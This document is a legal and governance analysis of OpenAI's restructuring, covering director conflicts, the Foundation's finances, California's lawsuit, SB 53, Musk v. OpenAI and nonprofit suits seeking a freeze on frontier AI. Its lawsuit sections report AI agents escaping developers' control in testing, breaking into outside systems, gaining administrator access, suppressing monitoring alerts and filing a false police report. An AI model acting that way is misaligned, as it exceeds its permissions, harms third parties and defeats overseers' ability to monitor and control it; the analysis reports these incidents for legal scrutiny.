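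Evidence from the Musk trial has given critics more reason to question directors' outside interests. According to the Report Card, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. His holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and Not for Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers.

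The Report Card calls this "a pattern of self-dealing". The holdings alone do not prove that, because a director can disclose an interest and leave the others to negotiate a fair price. But a director with a large personal stake in a contract loses the protection of the business judgment rule when voting on it. The stakes also matter for safety because a chipmaker's stockholders gain when OpenAI trains more and larger models. California and Delaware let the PBC's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Under a narrow test that considers only whether a director works for the company, every director except Altman would count as independent.

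**The mission and the safety teams.** The Report Card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and of dissolving four safety teams since then, but Not for Private Gain rates the mission as unchanged. The Report Card's details concern the wording of a mission statement and spread the four closures over roughly two years, so some must have come before the restructuring. The closures still matter to the committee because it depends on the PBC's safety researchers for most of what it knows.

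The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around 28 October 2026, and by early September the PBC had not published it. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what the committee did about the Hugging Face incident and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The two states did not demand this much detail, so OpenAI could probably satisfy them with an account of its grants, its research and the number of people who use ChatGPT for free.

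### The Foundation's money

At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, an undiluted 26% of OpenAI would be worth $325 billion, well above the roughly $200 billion that Not for Private Gain estimated in September. In March 2026, the Foundation made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

That $1 billion is about 0.5% of $200 billion. A private foundation, a type of charity with stricter rules, would have to spend about 5% a year, or $10 billion. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion pledge to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, at that rate the Foundation will spend most of the money for coping with AGI long after AGI is built.

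There are legitimate reasons for the Foundation to start slowly. Nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, and it loses votes when it sells them. A new charity that tried to give away $10 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it. Not for Private Gain itself praises the people the Foundation has hired, including Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the work on resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research.

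The coalition is more worried that the Foundation will cover the PBC's expenses. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners, but they appear to be paying with company money. If the Foundation spends $100 million on something the PBC would otherwise have paid for, the PBC saves $100 million. Other stockholders own 74% of that saving, so the Foundation has in effect given them $74 million. The same problem would arise if OpenAI used the Foundation's shares for the stake it has proposed giving the federal government.

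### California's lawsuit

In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta instead opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The politics did not obviously favour a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

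In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about it. OpenAI had assured people that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that it broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

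The complaint alleges that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed to the public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Associated Press reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

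Bonta also alleges that OpenAI stonewalled his investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. He says it responded to his subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, it weakens the case for supervising OpenAI by agreement. The 2025 terms require the leaders of both entities to meet the attorney general's office regularly, but those meetings did not give Bonta the information he says he needs.

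Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from its misconduct. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw misleading statements, they would come to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The injunction could matter more than either sum, because the court could use it to dictate how OpenAI tests its models.

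OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit singles the company out for a problem all the major labs share. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

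Pusateri is right that other developers share the problem. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a shared problem does not excuse a company's misleading statement. OpenAI's reply is more relevant to whether its testing was unreasonable.

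### What each claim has to prove

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, not charity law. The opening paragraphs of his complaint refer to the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI" and don't mention the mission, the safety committee or the memorandum. The table compares his two claims with others he might bring, including one under SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models.

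| Legal basis | What the state has to prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Charity law | The Foundation's directors knowingly acted against the mission, or their conduct posed a palpable threat to it | Injunction; removal of directors; repayment to the charity |
| The California memorandum | The Foundation broke a particular term | Compliance with the term |
| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's practices were unlawful or unfair, or its statements were likely to deceive the public | Injunction; return of money and profits; $2,500 per violation |
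| Public nuisance | OpenAI's testing unreasonably harmed or endangered a considerable number of people | Measures to end the danger |
| SB 53 | OpenAI broke its published safety framework or another duty in the statute | Up to $1 million per violation |

A charity case would depend heavily on what the directors knew. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If the directors missed the signs rather than ignoring them, the business judgment rule would probably protect them. The deception claim would survive, because assuring the public of constant oversight is misleading if nobody was watching, even if the speaker believed it. Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer relied on what it said.

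OpenAI could answer that words like "robust" are too vague to be false. That defence would work better for general assurances than for a specific statement about how the company monitors its tests. OpenAI could also argue that customers choose ChatGPT for its answers and do not care how the company secures its research computers. Bonta would reply that the law protects the public from deceptive business practices, and that the victims include people who never used an OpenAI product.

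The nuisance claim is harder, because Hugging Face is one company and much of the danger Bonta describes has not happened yet. According to IBTimes UK, he argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. OpenAI has a serious answer, which is that developers test models for hacking ability to learn what the models can do before release. A ruling that made such tests too risky could leave everyone knowing less. Bonta's best response is that he objects to how OpenAI ran the tests, since it could have turned on its monitoring and kept the tests shut down after the agents crashed a server.

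Bonta's choice of consumer law limits what the lawsuit can achieve. A judge who rules for him can order OpenAI to test its models safely, but not to put humanity ahead of its investors. The judge also has no reason under these claims to ask whether the Foundation's committee did its job, or to replace directors who failed at theirs. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable property that Bonta is responsible for protecting, whereas anything he recovered in a charity case would go back to the charitable purpose.

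Bonta can still bring a charity case, because the memorandum reserves all his rights, and the lawsuit may help him prepare one. Any internal documents showing that the PBC's directors knew about the escapes and put growth first would support his claim of unfair practices. They would also be evidence that the directors broke the rule requiring them to consider only the mission when deciding safety issues.

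### Making published promises enforceable

Consumer law lets officials with no authority over OpenAI's charity hold the company to its public statements. Only Delaware and California supervised the restructuring, but every state has a law against deceptive business practices. In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit also names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 states jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over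 documents about their safety incidents.

This approach has a weakness, since a company can avoid liability by promising less. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The statute also forbids materially false statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

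A developer still writes its own framework, and OpenAI now has two. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not for Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down". The older one commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and to work with outsiders on testing. The newer one leaves out the commitment to stop and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

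The Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the Frontier Governance Framework applies largely to models that OpenAI has released to others. The Hugging Face incident, which led to California's lawsuit, happened in internal testing, so a claim that OpenAI broke its SB 53 framework in that incident might fail. Bonta could respond that the framework itself is inadequate, because SB 53 requires developers to address the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

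Consumer law can apply to promises that OpenAI left out of the newer framework. The Preparedness Framework is still a public statement of how the company behaves, and it can mislead people if OpenAI does not follow it. For example, OpenAI wrote that it would update the framework before any model reached a critical level, and gave this as its reason for not yet specifying safeguards for such models. It then classed Astra as critical in hacking ability without making the update first. OpenAI responds that it paused some of its work on Astra and announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. A court would have to decide whether the original wording was a commitment or only a plan.

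Legislation could set requirements that do not depend on a company's choice of words. After the incident, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in favour of adding shutdown controls and independent audits to strengthen SB 53, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Such rules would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, which would answer its complaint about being singled out.

### A stock market listing

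OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares on a stock exchange in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N rights are in the PBC's certificate and the PBC cannot weaken them without the Foundation's written approval. The danger is that the Foundation will give that approval, since banks and large investors may ask for ordinary voting rights before they buy, and nine of the 11 people who would decide for the Foundation also sit on the board of the PBC, which wants to raise the money. Bonta would get 21 days' notice of a material cut to the Class N rights.

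The safety committee's approval right may be less secure, since it comes from a contract that the public has not seen. Not for Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive a stock market listing. A listing might settle the question, because American companies that sell shares to the public must file their certificates of incorporation and most of their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. They must also disclose large dealings with their own directors. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look closely at Altman's business interests before OpenAI lists.

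Selling new shares would also dilute the Foundation. If OpenAI issued 10% more shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would fall from 26% to about 23.6%. Stockholders who wanted to remove a PBC director would then need about 87% of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold, instead of 90%. That is a small change, but a listing would also make it much easier for the Foundation to sell its own shares.

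A listing would also make it easier for stockholders to sue over the balance between profit and the mission, because they would need to hold only $2 million of shares, rather than $25 billion at November's valuation. Some plaintiffs might care about the mission, but most would probably complain that the directors had neglected returns. Investors could also sue under securities law if OpenAI misled them about safety or the Foundation's powers when it sold its shares. This would give it another reason to describe both accurately, although any damages would go to the investors.

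If OpenAI's shares were publicly traded, the committee would also see any fall in their price after it halted a release. A 10% fall could reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by more than $30 billion in a day, which is more than its whole $25 billion pledge.

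## Musk v. OpenAI: whether a donor or an outside group can enforce the mission

Elon Musk sued OpenAI before either attorney general had opened a review of its restructuring. He filed his first case in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and withdrew it in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. In August he sued again in federal court, and his AI company, xAI, later joined as a plaintiff.

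Musk was one of OpenAI's largest donors. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026) put his gifts at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) reported total donations of $133.2 million for 2016 to 2020, so Musk supplied more than a quarter of the money.

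Musk gave to OpenAI through intermediaries. He first donated to YC.org, a nonprofit that accepted donations on OpenAI's behalf until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He then used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise the fund on which charity should receive it. OpenAI later argued that Musk had lost his right to sue by donating this way.

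### What Musk claimed

Musk's best-known theory was that OpenAI's founders had made an agreement with him. He said he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. The judge dismissed his claim of an express contract. She let him argue that the founders' conduct implied a contract, but later made him choose between that claim and unjust enrichment. He chose unjust enrichment in October 2025, so neither contract claim reached trial.

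Musk's fraud claim came from a quarrel in September 2017, when the founders were discussing how to raise more money. Musk told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie".

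California law treats a promise as fraudulent if the speaker never meant to keep it. OpenAI answered that enthusiasm is not a promise, and that Musk had already stopped his quarterly payments by then. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could persuade a jury. She thought the timing of the gifts might affect how much Musk had lost or whether he had sued in time, but not whether he had a claim.

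Musk also claimed breach of charitable trust, arguing that he had attached conditions to his gifts and OpenAI had broken them. His fallback claim was unjust enrichment, which lets a court make a defendant give up a benefit it would be unfair to keep, even without a valid contract.

Musk claimed that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's breach of duty. He had to show that Microsoft knew of the breach and gave substantial help. Microsoft pointed out that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had assured it in their contracts that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. But in 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's donors had paid for open research so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial. Evidence like Scott's statement could also help an attorney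 general who wanted to undo Microsoft's contracts with the charity.

Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's restructuring. In January 2026, his lawyers also estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained $79 billion to $134 billion, more than 2,000 times what he had given. They compared him to an early investor in a start-up, which fit poorly with his complaint that OpenAI had become a business. Before the trial, he made requests much better suited to a charity case, asking that any money go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

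### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Late in 2024, Musk asked the court to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company while the case was pending. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. A plaintiff who wants such an order before trial normally has to show that he will probably win. Musk had no written gift agreement and relied on emails and other messages between the founders. Gonzalez Rogers thought it a "toss-up" whether these had created a contract or a trust.

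The judge was much more sympathetic to Musk on what would follow if a trust existed. If he proved that it did and that it had been breached, the balance of fairness would favour him, because Altman and Brockman had promised at the start not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also accepted that using the public's charitable money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit does serious harm that a later payment cannot repair. She therefore offered an early trial.

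The trial still came too late to prevent the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025, six months before the jury heard the case. By then Microsoft, employees and other investors held ordinary shares in the new company. To rule for Musk, the judge would have had to take something away from these shareholders, not all of whom were accused of wrongdoing. In March 2025, she could have protected the charity by ordering OpenAI to delay the restructuring.

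### Whether his gifts created a trust

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject the remaining claims without a trial. On 15 January 2026 she refused, but dismissed two of the claims against Microsoft. Her ruling on the trust claim matters to any donor who wants to hold an AI nonprofit to its promises.

Because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, Musk had to show that he gave for a more specific purpose. He testified that he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Early emails gave him some support by showing, for example, that the founders had agreed the technology would belong to the foundation and serve "the good of the world".

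OpenAI replied that these terms only repeated what it had told everyone in its certificate and Charter. Donors always expect a charity to pursue its stated purpose, and if that expectation were enough to create a trust, every donor would have one to enforce. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts, and Musk had access to the filings but did not object. Musk did make one plainly specific gift, of Teslas for four employees he had named, and those employees received them.

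Gonzalez Rogers did not accept that a condition on a gift has to add something to the charity's own aims. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though the hospital already does medical research. This is sensible, since people usually give to charities whose aims they share. But a court still needs a way to distinguish a donor who set a condition from one who merely liked the mission. The judge left that to the trial, since at this stage she only had to decide whether a reasonable jury could believe Musk.

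Musk would have had trouble making his case. His clearest demand that OpenAI stay a nonprofit dates from September 2017, after he had made most of his gifts, and a donor can't normally add conditions to money he has already given. The demand could have applied to the rent he paid afterwards, including just under $10 million after he resigned in February 2018. On openness, OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation let the board decide when to release code. Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, a car company with stockholders, which would serve as "its cash cow", though he insisted at the time that OpenAI should remain philanthropic.

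His two terms were also quite different from the mission. OpenAI could meet both, by publishing every model it builds and remaining a pure nonprofit, and still release something that harms many people. If Musk had won on openness, a court might have had to order OpenAI to release technology that the charity's own directors thought too dangerous to give away. A donor's suit enforces the donor's terms, which may or may not be good for humanity.

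### Standing after giving through an intermediary

OpenAI mainly argued that Musk could not sue over gifts he had not made. Once he paid the donor-advised funds, they owned the money and could ignore his advice. On this view, Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org were the donors, and only they could have set conditions. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court would not let a donor sue his fund for charging excessive fees. OpenAI added that no court had ever let someone who gave through such a fund sue the charity that received the money.

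Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert*, in which the donor had sued the fund over fees he had never had a say in. Musk was suing the final recipient over the use of his gifts, and he had kept and used the right to advise where they went. Unlike the donor in *Pinkert*, he also claimed to have attached conditions. She was concerned that if giving through an intermediary ended a donor's standing, a large share of charitable gifts would become much harder to enforce.

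That concern is justified, because Vanguard has no reason to care whether an AI laboratory publishes its code. But the ruling leaves a gap, because OpenAI maintained that the funds had attached no conditions when they paid the money. If so, Musk's conditions must have come from his separate conversations with the founders, at a time when he had told the tax authorities that the money was no longer his. An appeals court could decide that he cannot disclaim ownership of the money for tax purposes and also enforce conditions on its use.

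The judge and OpenAI also disagreed about whether California law lets donors who give directly sue to enforce a charitable trust. An older edition of the Restatement expressly denied standing to the person who created the trust, unless that person had a special interest in it, but the current edition grants that person standing. Gonzalez Rogers followed the current edition because California courts generally treat it as an update of the old one. OpenAI said that no California court had adopted this change, and cited a 2007 decision that a donor needs a right to get the property back, a right Musk had disclaimed.

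OpenAI and Gonzalez Rogers also read the 2005 case over the heart surgery chair in opposite ways. OpenAI described it as a case about a donor who could reclaim his gift. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that if the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the conditions, the money would go to another University of California medical school, not back to the donor. Her account of the agreement is more convincing, but that donor had written conditions and a named institution next in line for the money, and Musk had neither. A donor to an AI laboratory could copy this arrangement by requiring that the gift go to another safety charity if the laboratory abandons its nonprofit structure.

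Whether section 5142, California's list of who may sue a charity, covers a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware had been an open question. OpenAI argued that the section applies only to corporations formed in California. In a footnote, the judge held that it covers OpenAI because OpenAI's assets, headquarters and alleged breaches were all in California. However, she is a federal trial judge, so California's own courts do not have to follow her on either question.

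### The trial and the time limits

The trial ran from April to May 2026. A judge, not a jury, decides claims such as breach of trust, but a federal judge may seat an advisory jury to help her with the facts. The jurors heard evidence about OpenAI's founding, its deals with Microsoft and Altman's dismissal in 2023. They found that Musk had sued too late, which decided the case.

In California, the time to sue usually starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or learns enough that he should have investigated. In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers put the limit at three years for fraud and two for unjust enrichment. Three years is also the usual limit for a beneficiary's claim against a trustee, and the table uses it for the trust claim and the claim against Microsoft. Musk filed in August 2024 and added Microsoft that November, so the cutoff date for the Microsoft claim is later.

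| Claim | Time allowed | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Three years | August 2021 |
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Three years | November 2021 |

Musk had a lot of warning before any of those dates. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him a draft of the for-profit company's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk responded by asking Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Given that statement, it is hard to conclude that he had no reason to investigate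 for another eleven months.

Musk answered that OpenAI changed gradually and didn't tell him how far it had gone. Altman had told him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had told him about the size of the profit caps or about OpenAI moving "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion.

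Even if the jurors were right about Musk, the rule is hard on donors when a mission erodes gradually. If he had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that charities may own businesses, that the nonprofit still controlled this one, and that every investor had agreed to put the mission first. Those were good arguments, and he might well have lost. By 2023 he had a stronger case on the merits, but his earlier suspicions counted against him. A donor has to sue while the evidence is still weak, or wait for better evidence and risk a ruling that he sued too late.

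To show that Altman had defrauded him, Musk had to say that he had believed Altman's assurances. The more he stressed how suspicious he had been of his co-founders, the weaker his fraud claim became and the earlier the limitations period started.

There are still good reasons for time limits. In 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees, a court could have returned the technology to the nonprofit with fairly little disruption. Between 2019 and 2024, Microsoft put $13.75 billion into the company, and thousands of people took jobs there. Someone who watches others build on a disputed arrangement for five years, and starts a competing company in the meantime, has a weaker claim to have it undone.

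A donor might get around the time limits by suing over each new act separately. California law sometimes allows a new filing period for each new breach, and the removal of the profit caps in October 2025 was clearly a new act. The state has much more time, because California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property. Rob Bonta or his successor could probably challenge the 2019 transfer of OpenAI's technology until at least March 2029. Either would have to explain why Bonta later agreed not to oppose the restructuring, though Bonta reserved his rights when he agreed.

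Because the jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time, nobody decided whether his gifts had created a trust, whether openness was one of its terms, whether OpenAI had broken that trust, or whether Microsoft knew about it. It is also still unknown whether a private plaintiff could persuade a court to reverse a restructuring that two attorneys general had accepted.

### What remains of the case

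The trial covered only the first phase of Musk's suit. The second consists mainly of competition claims, including allegations that OpenAI and Microsoft restrained trade, tried to monopolise the market and made exclusive deals. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects. None of these claims depends on OpenAI's charitable mission.

These leftover claims can delay an appeal, because the loser of one part of a federal case normally has to wait until the whole case is over. To appeal soon, Musk needs the judge to enter a separate judgment on the finished part, which she can do if she finds no good reason for delay. Even then, the appeal would mostly be about time limits, and a higher court that upheld the finding on those limits would not need to decide whether donors have standing. A settlement through mediation would also leave that question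 open. OpenAI might prefer this, since the January order is the most favourable ruling a donor to an AI nonprofit has obtained so far.

### Outsiders who gave nothing

Most people who worry about AGI have never given OpenAI money, but California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't require a plaintiff to be a donor. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under that law. Bonta sued OpenAI under the same law four days later.

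A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms that the companies' models could cause, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, it treated the staff time that a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy as lost property. The spending must respond to a threat to the group's mission, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count.

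Some of the four groups are better placed than others to meet this test. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so it could show that it took people off that work to respond to hacking by AI agents. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to deal with the dangers of AI, so OpenAI's lawyers will ask what other work it would have done instead. Each plaintiff must also connect its spending to each company. The groups were wise to choose a state court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot create standing in federal court by spending money to oppose something.

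The groups list incidents that involve more than one developer. They say AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also use the companies' own statements as evidence against them. Anthropic, for instance, told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

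The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta argue that the companies' practices are unlawful because they are a public nuisance and go against state policies on safe AI and computer security. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups want the court to condemn. Three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The other two are letting AI systems improve themselves and developing AGI or superintelligence at all.

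The plaintiffs in this suit say that building AGI is unlawful under present conditions, so they are not enforcing OpenAI's mission, which assumes that someone will build AGI and that OpenAI should help it go well. This claim gives them an advantage over Musk, because they don't have to prove what anybody promised in 2015 and can sue companies that never made such a promise. The time limits are also less of a problem, because most of the incidents happened in 2026.

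The remedy is much harder for the plaintiffs to win. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, as Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at hacking, or equally capable but so much cheaper to run that a company could afford ten times as many copies. The companies would also object that a freeze would let developers outside the case, including those in China, take the lead. Even a judge who believed every allegation might prefer to order safer testing and leave a general freeze to legislators.

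States have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight other states sued to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's request is more practical because a court can appoint an inspector, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a model shares human values.

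Companies that slow down voluntarily can also be sued for it. Bot Mutiny describes a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. In October, several of their leaders had publicly supported a slowdown. If the claim succeeds, developers will be more reluctant to coordinate on safety, and OpenAI will have another reason not to keep its promise to stop competing with a careful rival. A slowdown required by a court order or a law would carry much less of this risk than one agreed privately.

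### Rivals as enforcers

OpenAI described Musk's suit as an attempt by "a frustrated commercial competitor" to slow the market leader. A good deal of evidence supports this. Musk founded xAI in 2023, brought it into the case as a plaintiff and added competition claims to the charitable ones. He also tried to buy the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. If he had won the injunction he wanted, OpenAI would have struggled to raise money just when xAI was trying to catch up.

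Musk's suit revealed facts that neither state had published, including Brockman's notes and the caps on Microsoft's profits. His rivalry with OpenAI doesn't make this evidence false. Outsiders had guessed that the caps were as high as 100 times Microsoft's investment. According to Gonzalez Rogers, Microsoft was entitled to at most $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on the $2 billion of 2021, and $60 billion on the $10 billion of 2023. The last cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025.

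With these figures, the public can better judge the restructuring. After one increase, Microsoft's three caps totaled $104 billion. In October 2025, it exchanged its capped rights for shares worth about $135 billion, which have no cap. The comparison is rough, because the largest cap would have kept growing, to about $370 billion after ten increases, and Microsoft invested another $750 million in 2024. But a right to receive at most $104 billion in the future is worth less than $104 billion today. Someone defending the exchange would have to rely heavily on the later increases or on what Microsoft gave up in return.

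The best argument for wider private enforcement is that a private plaintiff who gets to trial puts witnesses under oath in public. An attorney general can keep the findings of a review confidential and may settle before anyone testifies. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court saw no reason to bar private suits from supplementing the attorney general's work, provided that the plaintiffs were few and had a real connection to the charity.

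But donor standing is a strange way to choose those plaintiffs. In principle it covers someone who gave $500 on clear conditions, but hardly anyone can afford to fight OpenAI in court for two years. Those who can are very rich, and a rich donor with strong views about one AI laboratory is quite likely to own or invest in another. Such a donor may also settle on terms that suit him. Musk could have dropped his charitable claims in exchange for concessions to xAI, and the charity would have got nothing.

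California already guards against this by letting the attorney general keep control of a suit that he authorises a relator to bring. Musk applied to become a relator and the attorney general refused. The refusal protected OpenAI from a competitor suing with the state's authority, but it also shows the weakness of the system. An attorney general who is negotiating with a charity, or has just made a deal with it, has little reason to authorise someone to challenge the outcome.

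A better compromise would be to let a rival prove the breach but not control or profit from the remedy. The court could require the attorney general's consent to any settlement, send all the money to the charitable purpose, and refuse orders that mainly hold back a competitor's products. These rules would give someone who only wanted to hurt OpenAI less to gain from suing, with very little loss to a donor who wanted his conditions kept.

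An advocacy group such as Public Citizen, which doesn't sell a chatbot, is less likely to sue for commercial advantage. The defendants in the November suit include Musk's own AI company, SpaceX Super Intelligence, and the plaintiffs quote his warning that AI could cause "civilization destruction".

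## The Microsoft agreement: who owns and may use an AGI

Musk was worried about Microsoft's position well before he sued. In May 2023 he texted Altman that Microsoft might have "de facto control over AGI", according to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). At the time, Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's models and a claim on the profits, and the models ran in its data centres. It did not own the models, and still does not.

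### What there is to own

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them and enough computers has a working system. Developers also guard their research methods, which they need to train the next model.

Trade secret law protects weights and methods for as long as the developer takes reasonable care to keep them secret. The developer can sue a thief, or an employee who takes the secrets to a rival, but not a rival that works out the same methods independently. Copyright covers the code that OpenAI's programmers write. It is unsettled whether copyright also covers weights, because American copyright requires a human author and a training run produces the weights automatically. A patent can stop others from using an invention even if they came up with it independently,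 but it generally expires twenty years after the application, and the owner has to publish how the invention works.

Owning one AGI system therefore does not mean owning the technology of AGI. If OpenAI builds one, Google could build another a month later, and OpenAI could object only if Google had stolen something or infringed a patent. OpenAI's ownership would also lose most of its value if it published the weights, since anyone with enough computing power could then run the system.

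The computers are ordinary property, and OpenAI rents many of the ones it uses. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

### Four meanings of ownership

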